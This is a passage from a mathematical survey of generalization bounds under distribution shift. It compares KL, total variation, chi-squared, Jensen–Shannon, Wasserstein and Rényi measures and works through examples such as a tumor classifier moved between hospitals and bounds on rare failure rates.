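At σ = 0.01 the training term is only 0.07, but the noise in each step has a typical length of σ√d = 10, while the gradient step is at most 0.01 long. Training may still make progress, because almost all of the noise is perpendicular to the gradient. If the gradients point in a consistent direction, they can move the parameters by up to 10 over 1,000 steps, while the noise moves them only about 0.3 along that direction. But the noise also moves the parameters about 316 in all the other directions combined, so the model will be useful only if the loss barely changes along most of them. If the noise is instead only as long as the gradient step, the bound is 59, which is too large to be informative because the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1.

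When the shift is large, the training term adds less than 0.07 to the bound. The tumor classifier's drop implies that D(P‖Q) is at least 0.17 nats. At that divergence, including the training term of 500/50,000 = 0.01 nats under the same square root raises the bound from 0.293 to 0.301.

### Using the variance of the gradient

The constant K covers the worst gradient that could occur, but a gradient that would be the same for any sample from P reveals nothing about S. Wang and Mao therefore replace K² with V_t, the expected squared distance between the gradient and its mean over the draw of the data:

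|E[R_Q(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ √((r²/n) Σ η²V_t/σ²) + √(2r² D(P‖Q)).

With V_t = 1 at every step and σ = 0.01, the first term is again 0.07. If only a tenth of the squared gradient length varies with the data, the first term falls to 0.022. However, V_t is an average over samples and training runs that the developer has not seen, so the developer cannot determine it from one run.

Wang and Mao use the result mainly as a reason to penalize large gradients during training. They trained on upright handwritten digits and tested on rotated ones. The penalty raised average accuracy from 58.4% to 61.2% for training without target data, and from 86.4% to 91.2% for a method that also uses unlabeled target images. They chose among models by accuracy on target validation data, which a vendor without data from Q could not do.

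These gains also do not quite match the theorem's prediction. At a rotation of 15 degrees, the model without the gradient penalty was already 97.5% accurate, which suggests that its gap on upright digits was at most a few points. At 45 degrees, the penalty raised accuracy by 8 points (53.9% to 62.0%), so most of that gain must come from a smaller shift gap, but the theorem's shift term does not change with the penalty.

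Liu and colleagues tighten the training term differently, by counting only the steps that use each example. For example i, let xᵢ be the number of those steps times η²K²/σ². When every step uses a single example and the loss lies between 0 and 1, their training term is the average over examples of the smaller of

½√xᵢ and √(1 − exp(−xᵢ/2)).

The first expression is smaller until xᵢ reaches about 3.2, and the second never exceeds 1. The shift term uses total variation. Suppose σ = 0.01 and each of the 1,000 steps uses a different example. Then xᵢ is 1 for 1,000 examples and 0 for the other 49,000, so the training term is 0.01 instead of 0.07. A full pass over the data takes 50,000 such steps and raises the term to 0.5. Liu and colleagues' bound for sampling without replacement reduces this only to 0.49.

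### Stability with a shift term

Noise is not the only way to limit dependence on the sample. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound uses uniform stability β, the most that the loss at any point can change when one training example disappears. Wang and Mao's total variation bound on the shift gap again holds for every model, so for a loss between 0 and M, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_Q ≤ L_S + 2β + (4nβ + M) √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) + M · TV(P,Q).

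The support vector machine with λ = 0.1 had an allowance of 0.047 for the first hospital, if patches are counted as independent. The tumor classifier's drop shows that TV(P,Q) is at least 0.293 for the worse hospital, whichever model the vendor installs there. The total allowance for the support vector machine there is therefore at least 0.047 + 0.293 = 0.34.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound is useful only if β falls faster than 1/√n. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) reviews a later result that only requires β to fall faster than 1/log n. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) shows that little further improvement is possible, because in the worst case the gap is of order γ + M/√n, where γ is the largest change in loss when one example is replaced. Even for a perfectly stable algorithm, this kind of argument therefore gives no better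 rate than a held-out sample of comparable size.

Finding γ is harder. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) points out that it requires a limit over every possible dataset, replacement and test point. Averaging over datasets relaxes this requirement, but the developer must still reason about unobserved data. The paper proposes quantities that the developer can certify from the available sample. Strong convexity of the training objective is one of the cleanest ways to limit how far one example can move the parameters, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), but neural networks' objectives generally lack it.

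Weaker notions of stability are easier to satisfy, but most of them control only the mean or the second moment of the gap, as *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) explains. One of these notions uses Wasserstein distance. Suppose that moving the parameters by one unit changes the loss by at most a, and that moving the data point by one unit changes it by at most b. Liu and colleagues show that

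E[R_Q(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ (a/n) Σ E[W₁(P_{W|Zᵢ}, P_W)] + b · W₁(P,Q).

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, P_W is the distribution of the trained parameters, and P_{W|Zᵢ} is their distribution given example i. The first term therefore measures how far a single example shifts the distribution of the trained parameters.

In the Gaussian problem from the previous section, we now use the absolute error |w − z|, for which a = b = 1, and keep n = 100 and σ = 1. With no shift, the true gap and the Wasserstein bound are both 0.0080, while the mutual information bound is 0.10. With the means 0.5 apart, the true gap is 0.105, and the two bounds are almost the same, at 0.508 for Wasserstein and 0.513 for mutual information. The training term in the Wasserstein bound is almost exact here, and nearly all the slack is in the shift term.

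This form also works for deterministic algorithms, for which I(W;S) can be infinite. Like uniform stability, it needs a loss that changes gradually, so a developer using the 0–1 loss has to smooth it or switch to total variation.

### Conditional mutual information

Another way to avoid infinite information is to measure it against a finite set of possibilities. In the supersample method, one imagines n pairs of points drawn from P. A fair coin Rᵢ decides which member of pair i goes into the training set, and the other serves as a test point. The question is then how much the trained model reveals about the coins to someone who can see all the pairs. This conditional mutual information is at most ln 2 per pair. With no shift and a loss between 0 and 1, it gives

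E[R_P(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2 I(W;Rᵢ | pair i)).

The proof depends on symmetry. If W carries no information about a coin, the two members of its pair are equally likely to be the training point, so the expected difference between test loss and training loss is zero.

Estimating R_Q directly would require every test point to come from Q and every training point to come from P. Choosing the training points by coin flip would take half of them from Q, and the vendor has no data from Q. Always training on the point from P would leave no coin flips for the model to contain information about. A fixed tumor classifier contains no information about any coin flip, but it still has a shift gap of 0.293.

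Liu and colleagues repair the method by splitting the gap into two differences, R_P − L_S and R_Q − R_P. They draw both members of every pair from P and use the coins to bound the first difference, then add TV(P,Q) to bound the second. The drawback is that the two terms no longer share a square root, so a training term of 0.07 adds its full 0.07 to the shift term.

### Augmentation and replay

Some training methods create a shift of their own. Data augmentation adds rotated, moved or recolored copies of the training images, so the model learns from an augmented distribution P even if deployment uses the original distribution Q. *The geometry of invariant learning* bounds the gap with three terms: the usual training term, a term measuring how much the model depends on the particular transformations drawn, and the shift term r√(2D(Q‖P)).

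This divergence is finite if augmentation leaves some images unchanged. If it leaves each image unchanged with probability ½, then P gives every event at least half the probability that Q does, so D(Q‖P) is at most ln 2. For the 0–1 loss, that limits the shift term to 0.59. Lowering the limit to 0.07 by this argument would require leaving 99% of images unchanged. The paper describes the resulting trade-off between reducing what the model retains about individual examples, which stronger transformations can do, and keeping P close to Q. Stronger transformations can also change the correct label, as when a rotation turns a 6 into a 9.

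The same decomposition applies when Q is the data distribution at a new hospital. Recoloring could reduce the shift term if it gave some probability to the new scanner's colors.

Continual learning, in which a model learns tasks in sequence, also changes the training distribution. To limit forgetting, many systems replay a small buffer of old examples alongside the current task. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (Wen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between the loss on this combined sample and the average risk over all tasks. Wen, Gong and colleagues derive mutual-information, supersample and Langevin versions, none of which has a shift term. They justify this by arguing that a randomly chosen buffer makes the training loss an unbiased estimate of the loss over all tasks.

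That holds in general only if the system replays everything. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 examples from the current task and 100 from one old task. A constant model that is always right on the current task and always wrong on the old one has a training loss of 100/1,100 ≈ 0.09, but its average risk over the two tasks is 0.5. The model contains no information about the data, so Wen and colleagues' first theorem would give a gap of zero between training loss and average risk, when the gap is 0.41.

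The theorem leaves out a term for the shift between the training mixture and the mixture that defines the risk. Old examples make up 9% of the first and 50% of the second, so this shift, measured in total variation, is 0.41 if the two tasks share no data. The developer knows both proportions and could therefore remove the shift by weighting the old examples more heavily in the training loss, without any data from deployment.

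## Choosing the divergence that measures the shift

The size of the shift term depends on how we measure the distance from P to Q. For a fixed model w, the shift gap R_Q(w) − R_P(w) is the difference between the model's average loss under Q and under P. Agrawal and Horel (2020), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, compare the two main families of measures that can bound this difference.

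An integral probability metric is the largest difference between a function's mean under P and its mean under Q, over all functions in a chosen class. If the class contains the loss, the metric bounds the shift gap by definition. The metric is total variation when the class is all functions with values between 0 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance W₁ when the class is all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance.

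An f-divergence is an average of some function of the density ratio,

D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(p(Z)/q(Z))],

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x ln x gives KL divergence, (x − 1)² gives chi-squared, written χ², and (√x − 1)² gives squared Hellinger, written H². Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is the average of D(P‖C) and D(Q‖C), where C is the equal mixture of P and Q. Total variation is the only measure that belongs to both families.

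For a loss between 0 and M, total variation gives |R_Q(w) − R_P(w)| ≤ M · TV(P,Q). A loss that is M wherever q exceeds p, and 0 elsewhere, reaches this limit exactly. No valid bound that uses only the range of the loss can therefore be smaller. For the other f-divergences above, Liu and colleagues obtain the limit M√(D_f(P‖Q)/(2f″(1))), where f″(1) is the curvature of f at 1. Some of these divergences also work under weaker conditions on the loss:

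| Measure | Limit on the shift gap | Condition on the loss | When P and Q cover different outcomes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | M · TV(P,Q) | Between 0 and M | At most 1 | Does not split exactly into parts |
| D(P‖Q) | √(2r² D(P‖Q)) | r-sub-Gaussian under Q | Infinite if P has outcomes that Q lacks | Tail condition concerns the unseen distribution |
| D(Q‖P) | √(2r² D(Q‖P)) | r-sub-Gaussian under P | Infinite if Q has outcomes that P lacks | No bound for entirely new conditions |
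| χ²(P‖Q) | √(v · χ²(P‖Q)) | Variance at most v under Q | Infinite if P has outcomes that Q lacks | Can be infinite even when P and Q cover the same outcomes |
| Squared Hellinger | M√H²(P,Q) | Between 0 and M | At most 2 | Vacuous once H² reaches 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | √(8r² JS(P,Q)) | r-sub-Gaussian under the mixture C | At most ln 2 | Vacuous for the 0–1 loss once JS reaches 1/2 |
| Wasserstein | b · W₁(P,Q) | Changes by at most b per unit of distance | Depends on how far apart the outcomes are | Needs a known b, and excludes the 0–1 loss |

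Papers can define the same divergence with different constant factors, so anyone using a value from one paper in another paper's bound should check the definitions first. Agrawal and Horel define total variation as twice the quantity in the table, as does *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025). Some authors halve the squared Hellinger divergence so that it runs from 0 to 1.

### Two outcomes

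Suppose the data have two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, with P(1) = 0.3, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. The table gives the bound on the shift gap for three values of Q(1). The chi-squared row uses v = 1/4, the largest variance such a loss can have.

| Measure | Q(1) = 0.1 | Q(1) = 0.5 | Q(1) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| D(Q‖P) | 0.241 | 0.209 | 0.422 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.255 | 0.205 | 0.484 |
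| Squared Hellinger | 0.257 | 0.205 | 0.572 |
| D(P‖Q) | 0.277 | 0.203 | infinite |
| χ²(P‖Q) | 0.333 | 0.200 | infinite |

Total variation gives the exact worst case in every column. The other divergences rank differently in tightness depending on the direction of the shift. Chi-squared gives the loosest bound when outcome 1 becomes rarer and matches total variation when Q(1) is 0.5. Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal when they estimated the mean of a binary variable with the same probabilities.

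For small shifts, the choice among these f-divergences hardly matters. If Q(1) is 0.29, total variation gives 0.010 and the others give 0.011. When the density ratio is close to 1, only the curvature of f at 1 affects the divergence, and Liu and colleagues' formula divides by that curvature.

As outcome 1 becomes rarer in deployment, two of the limits become vacuous before Q(1) reaches 0. The chi-squared limit reaches 1 when Q(1) is 0.02, and the limit from D(P‖Q) reaches 1 when Q(1) is about 0.00017.

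### Using the error rate under P

Total variation is the best choice when the range of the loss is all one knows. A vendor usually knows more, because held-out data give an estimate of R_P. The chi-squared bound can use this information. With the two distributions swapped, the shift gap is

R_Q(w) − R_P(w) = E_P[(q(Z)/p(Z) − 1)(ℓ(w,Z) − R_P(w))],

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the right-hand side to √(χ²(Q‖P) · Var_P(ℓ)). The variance is now that of the loss under P, which the vendor can estimate. For the 0–1 loss it is R_P(1 − R_P), or 0.033 for the tumor classifier with its error rate of 0.034.

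Suppose the new hospital differed from the old ones only in the frequency of one binary feature, which was 0.1 instead of 0.3. Then χ²(Q‖P) would be 0.190, and the error rate could rise by at most √(0.033 × 0.190) ≈ 0.079. The total variation bound on the rise would be 0.200.

The same inequality also gives a bound for the Gaussian mean problem, where D(Q‖P) gave none. The chi-squared bound requires only that the loss have finite variance under P, and this variance is 2 for a large training sample. When the means are 0.5 apart, the bound is √(2 × 0.284) ≈ 0.75, compared with 0.87 from D(P‖Q) and a true gap of 0.25.

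Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, offer a more general way to use a known error rate. They start from the fact that processing data cannot increase an f-divergence. If one reduces each data point to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the model misclassifies it, the divergence between the two distributions of answers is at most D_f(P‖Q). For KL divergence and the 0–1 loss, this means

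R_P ln(R_P/R_Q) + (1 − R_P) ln((1 − R_P)/(1 − R_Q)) ≤ D(P‖Q).

Liu, Fan and Gündüz apply their inequalities to privacy, memorization and generalization without shift, but the inequalities hold for any two distributions. For the tumor classifier, with D(P‖Q) at 0.17 nats, solving for R_Q gives an upper limit of 0.244, while the square-root bound gives 0.034 + 0.292 = 0.326. The error rate at the worse hospital was 0.327, so D(P‖Q) must be higher than 0.17 nats, at least 0.27.

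In the two-outcome example, where the loss equals the outcome, this approach gives the exact gap of 0.200 for every divergence in the first column. The differences in that column therefore come from the square-root formulas, which discard some of the information that the divergence and the known risk provide together. With more than two outcomes, the reduction to a yes-or-no answer usually loses information too.

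### Moving the mass in two stages

An f-divergence compares the probabilities of each outcome but doesn't account for how similar different outcomes are. Wasserstein distance accounts for similarity, but it counts every movement of mass, even when only the relative frequencies of two distant outcomes change. Liu and colleagues combine the two approaches by transforming Q into P in two stages, through an intermediate distribution η. An f-divergence measures the change from Q to η, and an integral probability metric measures the change from η to P.

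For a fixed model, a loss that is r-sub-Gaussian under Q and changes by at most b per unit of distance satisfies

R_Q(w) − R_P(w) ≤ √(2r² D(η‖Q)) + b · W₁(η,P)

for every choice of η. To prove this, write the gap as (R_Q − R_η) + (R_η − R_P) and apply the KL bound to the first difference and the Wasserstein bound to the second. Setting η = P gives the pure KL bound and η = Q gives the pure Wasserstein bound. Liu and colleagues' full theorem moves pairs of a model and a data point, so one calculation covers the training term as well.

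Suppose a single number describes each tissue image. The old scanner gives 0.01 for healthy tissue and 0.99 for tumor, while the new one gives exactly 0 and 1. The share of images showing tumors also falls from 30% to 10%. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance.

No image value occurs at both hospitals, so both KL divergences are infinite and total variation is 1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.206, which gives a limit of 2.06. All of these limits are vacuous. Let η be the distribution with the new scanner's values and the old tumor rate. Changing the tumor rate contributes 0.277, the KL limit from the two-outcome example, and moving every image by 0.01 contributes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The total is 0.377, and the largest gap any such loss can produce is 0.28.

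KL and chi-squared divergence rule out any η that puts mass where Q has none, so the second stage must carry all of that mass. The method therefore works well when each unmatched outcome has a close counterpart in the other distribution. It also depends on choosing a good η, although a poor choice loosens the bound without invalidating it.

### Many small changes at once

Small changes in each pixel of an image can add up. Consider two Gaussian distributions, P and Q, in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit. All coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1, and the mean of each differs by 0.1 between P and Q. The shift in any single coordinate is hard to detect, with a total variation of 0.04 and a KL divergence of 0.005 nats.

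KL divergence adds up over independent coordinates, so the total is 784 × 0.005 = 3.92 nats. For a loss between 0 and 1, the limit is √(3.92/2) = 1.40, which is vacuous. We find the total variation by projecting the data onto the line through the two means, which are 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 apart. It is 2Φ(1.4) − 1 = 0.84, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Squared Hellinger gives a limit of 1.12, Jensen–Shannon 0.995 and chi-squared about 25.

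Wang and Mao add a second upper bound on total variation, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which replaces √(D/2) with √(1 − exp(−D)) and so never exceeds 1. With 3.92 nats it gives 0.990, which is tighter than 1.40 but no more useful to a hospital. Even the exact total variation, 0.84, is too large to help much, because it allows for a loss that is 1 on the Q side of the midpoint between the means and 0 on the other side. A digit classifier's errors may not follow that line, but a bound that uses only the range of the loss must cover the case where they do.

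The Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians is 2.8, so the limit is 2.8b, where b is the loss's Lipschitz constant. This is below 0.84 only if b is less than 0.3. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists the logistic and Huber losses among those with a finite b, but the value of b depends on the model as well as the loss. For a linear classifier with logistic loss and fixed labels, b is at most the length of the weight vector, which the vendor can calculate. For a deep network, the exact value is much harder to find, and a safe upper limit on b may be far too large to give a useful bound.

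The KL bound was vacuous because it used only the range of the loss. A small b would tighten it as much as it tightens the Wasserstein bound. Agrawal and Horel describe a result of Bobkov and Götze that Wasserstein distance is bounded by a multiple of the square root of KL divergence if and only if every function with b = 1 is r-sub-Gaussian for some fixed r. Gaussian distributions with independent coordinates of variance 1 meet this condition with r = 1 in any dimension. A loss with constant b is therefore b-sub-Gaussian, and the KL limit becomes √(2b² × 3.92) = 2.8b, the same as the Wasserstein limit. If b were 0.1, both would be 0.28.

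### Jensen–Shannon divergence when outcomes do not match

If some outcomes are possible under P but not under Q, D(P‖Q) is infinite, and so is Wu and colleagues' bound. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on Transfer Generalization Gap Based on Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Jose and Simeone, 2020) avoids this by comparing both distributions with their equal mixture C. Every event has at least half the probability under C that it has under either P or Q, so neither D(P‖C) nor D(Q‖C) can exceed ln 2.

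The proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan argument twice. Going from the risk under Q to the risk under C costs D(Q‖C)/t + tr²/2. Going from there to the loss on training point i costs (D(P‖C) + I(W;Zᵢ))/t + tr²/2. Adding the two costs, choosing the best t and averaging over the training points gives

E[R_Q(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ (1/n) Σ √(8r²(JS(P,Q) + ½ I(W;Zᵢ))).

With no shift, this bound is √2 times as large as the corresponding mutual-information bound, because the two steps of the argument still each add to it. Jose and Simeone also allow unequal weights in the mixture and in the average of the two divergences. As the weight of P in the mixture goes to zero and the weights in the average are adjusted to match, their bound approaches the one with D(P‖Q).

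The Jensen–Shannon bound is always finite for a sub-Gaussian loss, but it can still be vacuous. For the 0–1 loss and two distributions with no outcome in common, the shift term is √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18. X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH come close to this case. Zech and colleagues' network distinguished them so reliably that the shift term is at least 1.17, compared with at least 1.9 using KL divergence.

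Jose and Simeone test their bound on data that take the values 0, 1 and 2. P assigns probability 0.48 to the value 0 and 0.52 to the value 1, while Q covers only 1 and 2. The loss is the squared error of an estimated mean and lies between 0 and 4. If Q assigns equal probability to 1 and 2, the Jensen–Shannon upper bound on the shift term is 3.30. The total variation is 0.5, which gives an upper bound of 2, and the true gap for a large sample is 0.96.

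They report that the Jensen–Shannon bound is tighter than an earlier one based on f(x) = |x − 1|. This doesn't show that it beats total variation, because the earlier bound's divergence is twice the total variation, so multiplying it by the range of the loss gives 4 instead of 2. For bounded losses, Jensen–Shannon divergence is an alternative to KL divergence, but its bound is no tighter than the one from total variation. Unlike total variation, it also covers unbounded losses that are sub-Gaussian under the mixture.

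### Why total variation is not always the best choice

The log loss, the squared error on unbounded data and many other losses have no upper limit M, so total variation gives no bound. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.001 under Q and 0 under P, and the loss is 1,000,000 on that outcome and 0 on all others. The total variation can be as small as 0.001 while the risk rises by 1,000 from P to Q. Any useful bound for such losses has to restrict their tails, their variance or how quickly they change.

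Among the measures that can handle unbounded losses, chi-squared places the weakest condition on the loss but a strong one on the distributions. If P and Q are Gaussian with the same mean and P has twice the variance of Q, χ²(P‖Q) is infinite, although D(P‖Q) is only 0.15 nats. With the variances reversed, χ²(P‖Q) is 0.155. Liu and colleagues find that the chi-squared bound is then tighter than the KL bound in their Gaussian mean problem once the sample is large enough.

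The second advantage of KL divergence is that it splits exactly into parts. Wang and Mao use the chain rule

D(Q‖P) = D(Q_X‖P_X) + D(Q_{Y|X}‖P_{Y|X}),

where the last term is an average over inputs from Q. The first term measures the change in the inputs and the second the change in the labels given the inputs, so an analyst can treat them separately. The chain rule is also what put the mutual information and the divergence under one square root, and what allowed the information from each step of noisy gradient descent to be added up.

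For total variation, this equality becomes an inequality, which can be loose. In the Gaussian example, the total variations of the 784 coordinates add up to about 31, while the true value is 0.84. The exact split does not solve the problem Chen and Xia raised about inputs that never occur under P. They replace the usual label term with one based on entropic optimal transport, a smoothed form of the transport problem behind Wasserstein distance, and show how to estimate it from samples.

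Total variation can also be hard to compute, which is another, weaker reason to avoid it. *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) shows that computing it exactly is #P-complete for distributions made of independent binary variables. This means that it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. KL, chi-squared and Hellinger divergence are easy to calculate for these distributions because the variables can be handled separately. The proof uses the difference between two total variations to express the answer to a known hard problem, counting how many subsets of a list of integers have a given product.

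The total variation distance is often easier to approximate than to compute exactly. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) gives an efficient way to do this when the variables are independent. But *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) shows that even approximating the distance to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard for sparse Bayesian networks, where each variable depends directly on only a few others.

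For a guarantee, a small absolute error is usually acceptable. If one can sample from P and calculate both densities, the average of max(0, 1 − q(z)/p(z)) over draws from P is an unbiased estimate of the total variation. With 10,000 draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.012 at 95% confidence. A vendor faces a greater obstacle, because nobody knows the densities of hospital images.

Developers who want to reduce the shift have another reason to choose KL divergence. Some methods reduce the shift by training a network to produce internal features with similar distributions under P and Q. Wang and Mao argue that KL divergence is usually easier and more stable to minimize than the alternatives, and that reducing it also lowers total variation. In the rotated-digit tests, the method that aligned features by KL divergence, using unlabeled target images, reached 86.4%, while a method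 that used Wasserstein distance averaged 64.6%. These figures compare complete training methods, so they do not show which divergence gives the tighter guarantee.

A total variation bound can also be too weak when the acceptable error rate is very small. If a failure has probability one in a million under P and the total variation is 0.01, the bound allows a failure rate of about one in a hundred under Q. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* describes additive and multiplicative ways of moving from one distribution to another. A multiplicative bound is more useful for rare failures, and it requires bounding the density ratio itself or a measure such as Rényi divergence that gives more weight to large ratios.

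## Bounding the probability of rare failures

A pathologist who checks every result may tolerate a 3% error rate in a tumor classifier. For a system that sets drug doses or brakes trains, the acceptable rate of dangerous failures may be one in a million. Let A be the set of data points on which the trained model fails dangerously. Then P(A) and Q(A) are its rates of dangerous failure in training conditions and in deployment. They are also its risks under a loss that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere.

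The total variation bound is Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P,Q). With a total variation of 0.01, as in the previous section's example, it limits a failure with probability 10⁻⁶ under P to about 1% under Q. Because the bound is additive, a model that failed a thousand times less often under P would have almost the same limit. To certify a failure probability of even 10⁻⁵ under Q, the vendor would have to show that the total variation is at most 9 × 10⁻⁶. A multiplicative bound, Q(A) ≤ c · P(A), avoids this problem because it shrinks along with P(A).

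### The exact worst case under a KL limit

KL divergence lies between these two cases. Write p for P(A) and q for Q(A). The yes-or-no reduction of Liu, Fan and Gündüz, applied to whether a data point falls in A, gives

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D(Q‖P).

The left side is the binary KL divergence. It is zero at q = p and grows as q rises above p, so the largest q that satisfies the inequality is an upper limit on the failure rate. Finding that q is called inverting the binary KL divergence. There is no simple formula for it, but a computer can find it quickly by bisection.

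When p = 10⁻⁶ and D(Q‖P) = 0.1 nats, the limit on q is about 1.2%. At q = 0.0119, the first term is 0.1117 and the second is −0.0118, which add up to just under 0.1. Pinsker's inequality, the square-root bound from earlier sections, allows an increase of √(0.1/2), or about 22 percentage points, whatever the value of p.

No better limit is possible from p and D(Q‖P) alone, because some Q attains this one. That Q multiplies the probability of every point in A by about 11,900 and the probability of every other point by 0.988. The divergence can stay small despite such a large increase because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio over deployment. The logarithm is only about 9.4 on A, and A makes up only 1.2% of deployment, so A contributes little to the average.

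It also means that improving the model does little to lower the limit. Reducing p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ lowers it only from 1.2% to 0.7%. The limit is weaker still if the divergence is measured in the other direction. If D(P‖Q) is 0.1 nats, the limit is 9.5% and stays there as p goes to zero, because D(P‖Q) is an average under P, which gives almost no weight to A.

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues show in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) that the limit becomes trivial once D(Q‖P) reaches ln(1/p), because Q could then consist entirely of failures. For a one-in-a-million failure, this threshold is 13.8 nats. The X-ray distributions at Mount Sinai and NIH differ by at least 7.5 nats, which is enough for a one-in-a-million failure rate to rise to 59%.

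*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the same reduction to find the worst case over every distribution within a given f-divergence of P. The paper applies this reduction to prediction sets, sets of labels meant to contain the right one with a stated probability.

### A multiplicative bound from Hölder's inequality

Let L(z) = q(z)/p(z) be the density ratio, and suppose that Q puts no mass where P has none. Then Q(A) is the expectation under P of L times the indicator of A, which is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. Hölder's inequality splits the expectation of a product into two factors. For any α > 1,

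Q(A) = E_P[L · 1_A] ≤ (E_P[L^α])^(1/α) · P(A)^((α−1)/α).

The first factor is a moment of the density ratio. The Rényi divergence of order α expresses the same moment on a logarithmic scale:

D_α(Q‖P) = ln(E_P[L^α]) / (α − 1).

Substituting gives

Q(A) ≤ (P(A) · exp(D_α(Q‖P)))^((α−1)/α).

As α approaches 1, D_α approaches the KL divergence, but the exponent goes to 0 and the bound goes to 1. A bound based on KL divergence therefore needs the binary inversion.

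At α = 2, exp(D₂) equals 1 + χ²(Q‖P). If chi-squared is at most 1, a failure with probability p = 10⁻⁶ under P has probability at most √(2 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.14% under Q. The chi-squared bound from the previous section is slightly tighter, at p + √(p(1 − p)χ²) ≈ 0.10%. A chi-squared of 1 guarantees only that the total variation is at most 0.5 and D(Q‖P) is at most 0.69 nats, which on their own would give limits of 50% and 6.8%, respectively.

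As α goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 1 and exp(D_α) becomes the largest value of the density ratio. If no outcome is more than 10 times as likely under Q as under P, then Q(A) ≤ 10 · P(A) = 10⁻⁵. The bound on Q(A) is a constant multiple of P(A) only in this limit, and at any finite α it falls more slowly than P(A).

The best order α depends on the distributions. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) points out that the bound often falls and then rises as α increases, so one has to search for the minimum. Suppose P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is the same distribution shifted by 0.5. For a failure with probability one in a million under P, inverting the KL divergence bounds the probability under Q at 1.5%, and order 2 bounds it at 0.11%. The best order is about 10.5, which gives a bound of 0.0012%. The true worst case, in which the model fails on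 all values above 4.75, is 0.00105%. The density ratio is unbounded here, so the infinite order gives no useful bound.

A change in spread does more damage than this change in mean. According to *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018), the Rényi divergence between two normal distributions is finite only for orders below σ_Q²/(σ_Q² − σ_P²) when Q is the wider one. This limit is 11 if the variance rises by 10% and 2 if it doubles. The actual failure rate can also rise sharply. If the model fails on the most extreme millionth of the training distribution, doubling the variance raises the failure rate to about 1 in 1,850.

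The argument also covers a loss that measures how severe each failure is. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) proves the bound for any nonnegative loss, following Bégin and colleagues. At order 2, the bound becomes R_Q ≤ √((1 + χ²(Q‖P)) · E_P[ℓ²]), so the vendor needs the mean squared loss under P instead of the failure rate.

### Importance weighting

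A developer who knows the density ratio L can also use it to estimate R_Q from held-out losses. Because R_Q(w) = E_P[L(Z)ℓ(w,Z)], multiplying each loss by L and averaging the results gives an estimate that is correct on average. This technique is called importance weighting.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, considers a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and if both testers weighted their results by that ratio, they would both report 90.7%.

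Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the reliability of such an estimate depends on the same divergences. The variance of the weights under P is exp(D₂(Q‖P)) − 1, which is χ²(Q‖P). If no weight exceeds B and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then for a fixed model and m held-out points, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_Q ≤ weighted average loss + 2B ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2 exp(D₂(Q‖P)) ln(1/δ)/m).

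With B = 10, chi-squared equal to 1, 10,000 points and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.037. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses B but not chi-squared, gives a margin of 0.136 in the form that Cortes and colleagues state.

A few importance weights can dominate the average when the deployment distribution Q is wider than the training distribution P. In one of Cortes and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of the training data was 0.3 times that of the deployment data, and a classifier trained with importance weights still had an error rate near 50% after 5,000 examples. Training succeeded fairly quickly when the ratio was 0.75. The variance of the weights is finite only when the ratio is above about 0.71.

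Importance weighting adds little when failures are so rare that the held-out sample contains none. The weighted average is then zero whatever the weights are, so the bound equals the margin. After 3 million trials without a failure, with the same B and chi-squared, the formula above gives a bound of 0.0020. A sharper version in the same paper applies Hölder's inequality to the variance of the weighted loss, and solving it for R_Q gives 0.000032. Bounding P(A) first and multiplying by 10 gives 0.00001.

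Germain, Habrard and colleagues carry the multiplicative approach over to PAC-Bayes theory, where the guarantee covers a model drawn at random from a learned distribution. In *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015), they draw two models independently and consider a task with two labels. The two models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so

average risk = ½ × P(they disagree) + P(both are wrong),

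where both probabilities are under the distribution in question. Disagreement under Q requires no labels. For the second term, Germain and colleagues use Hölder's inequality to get

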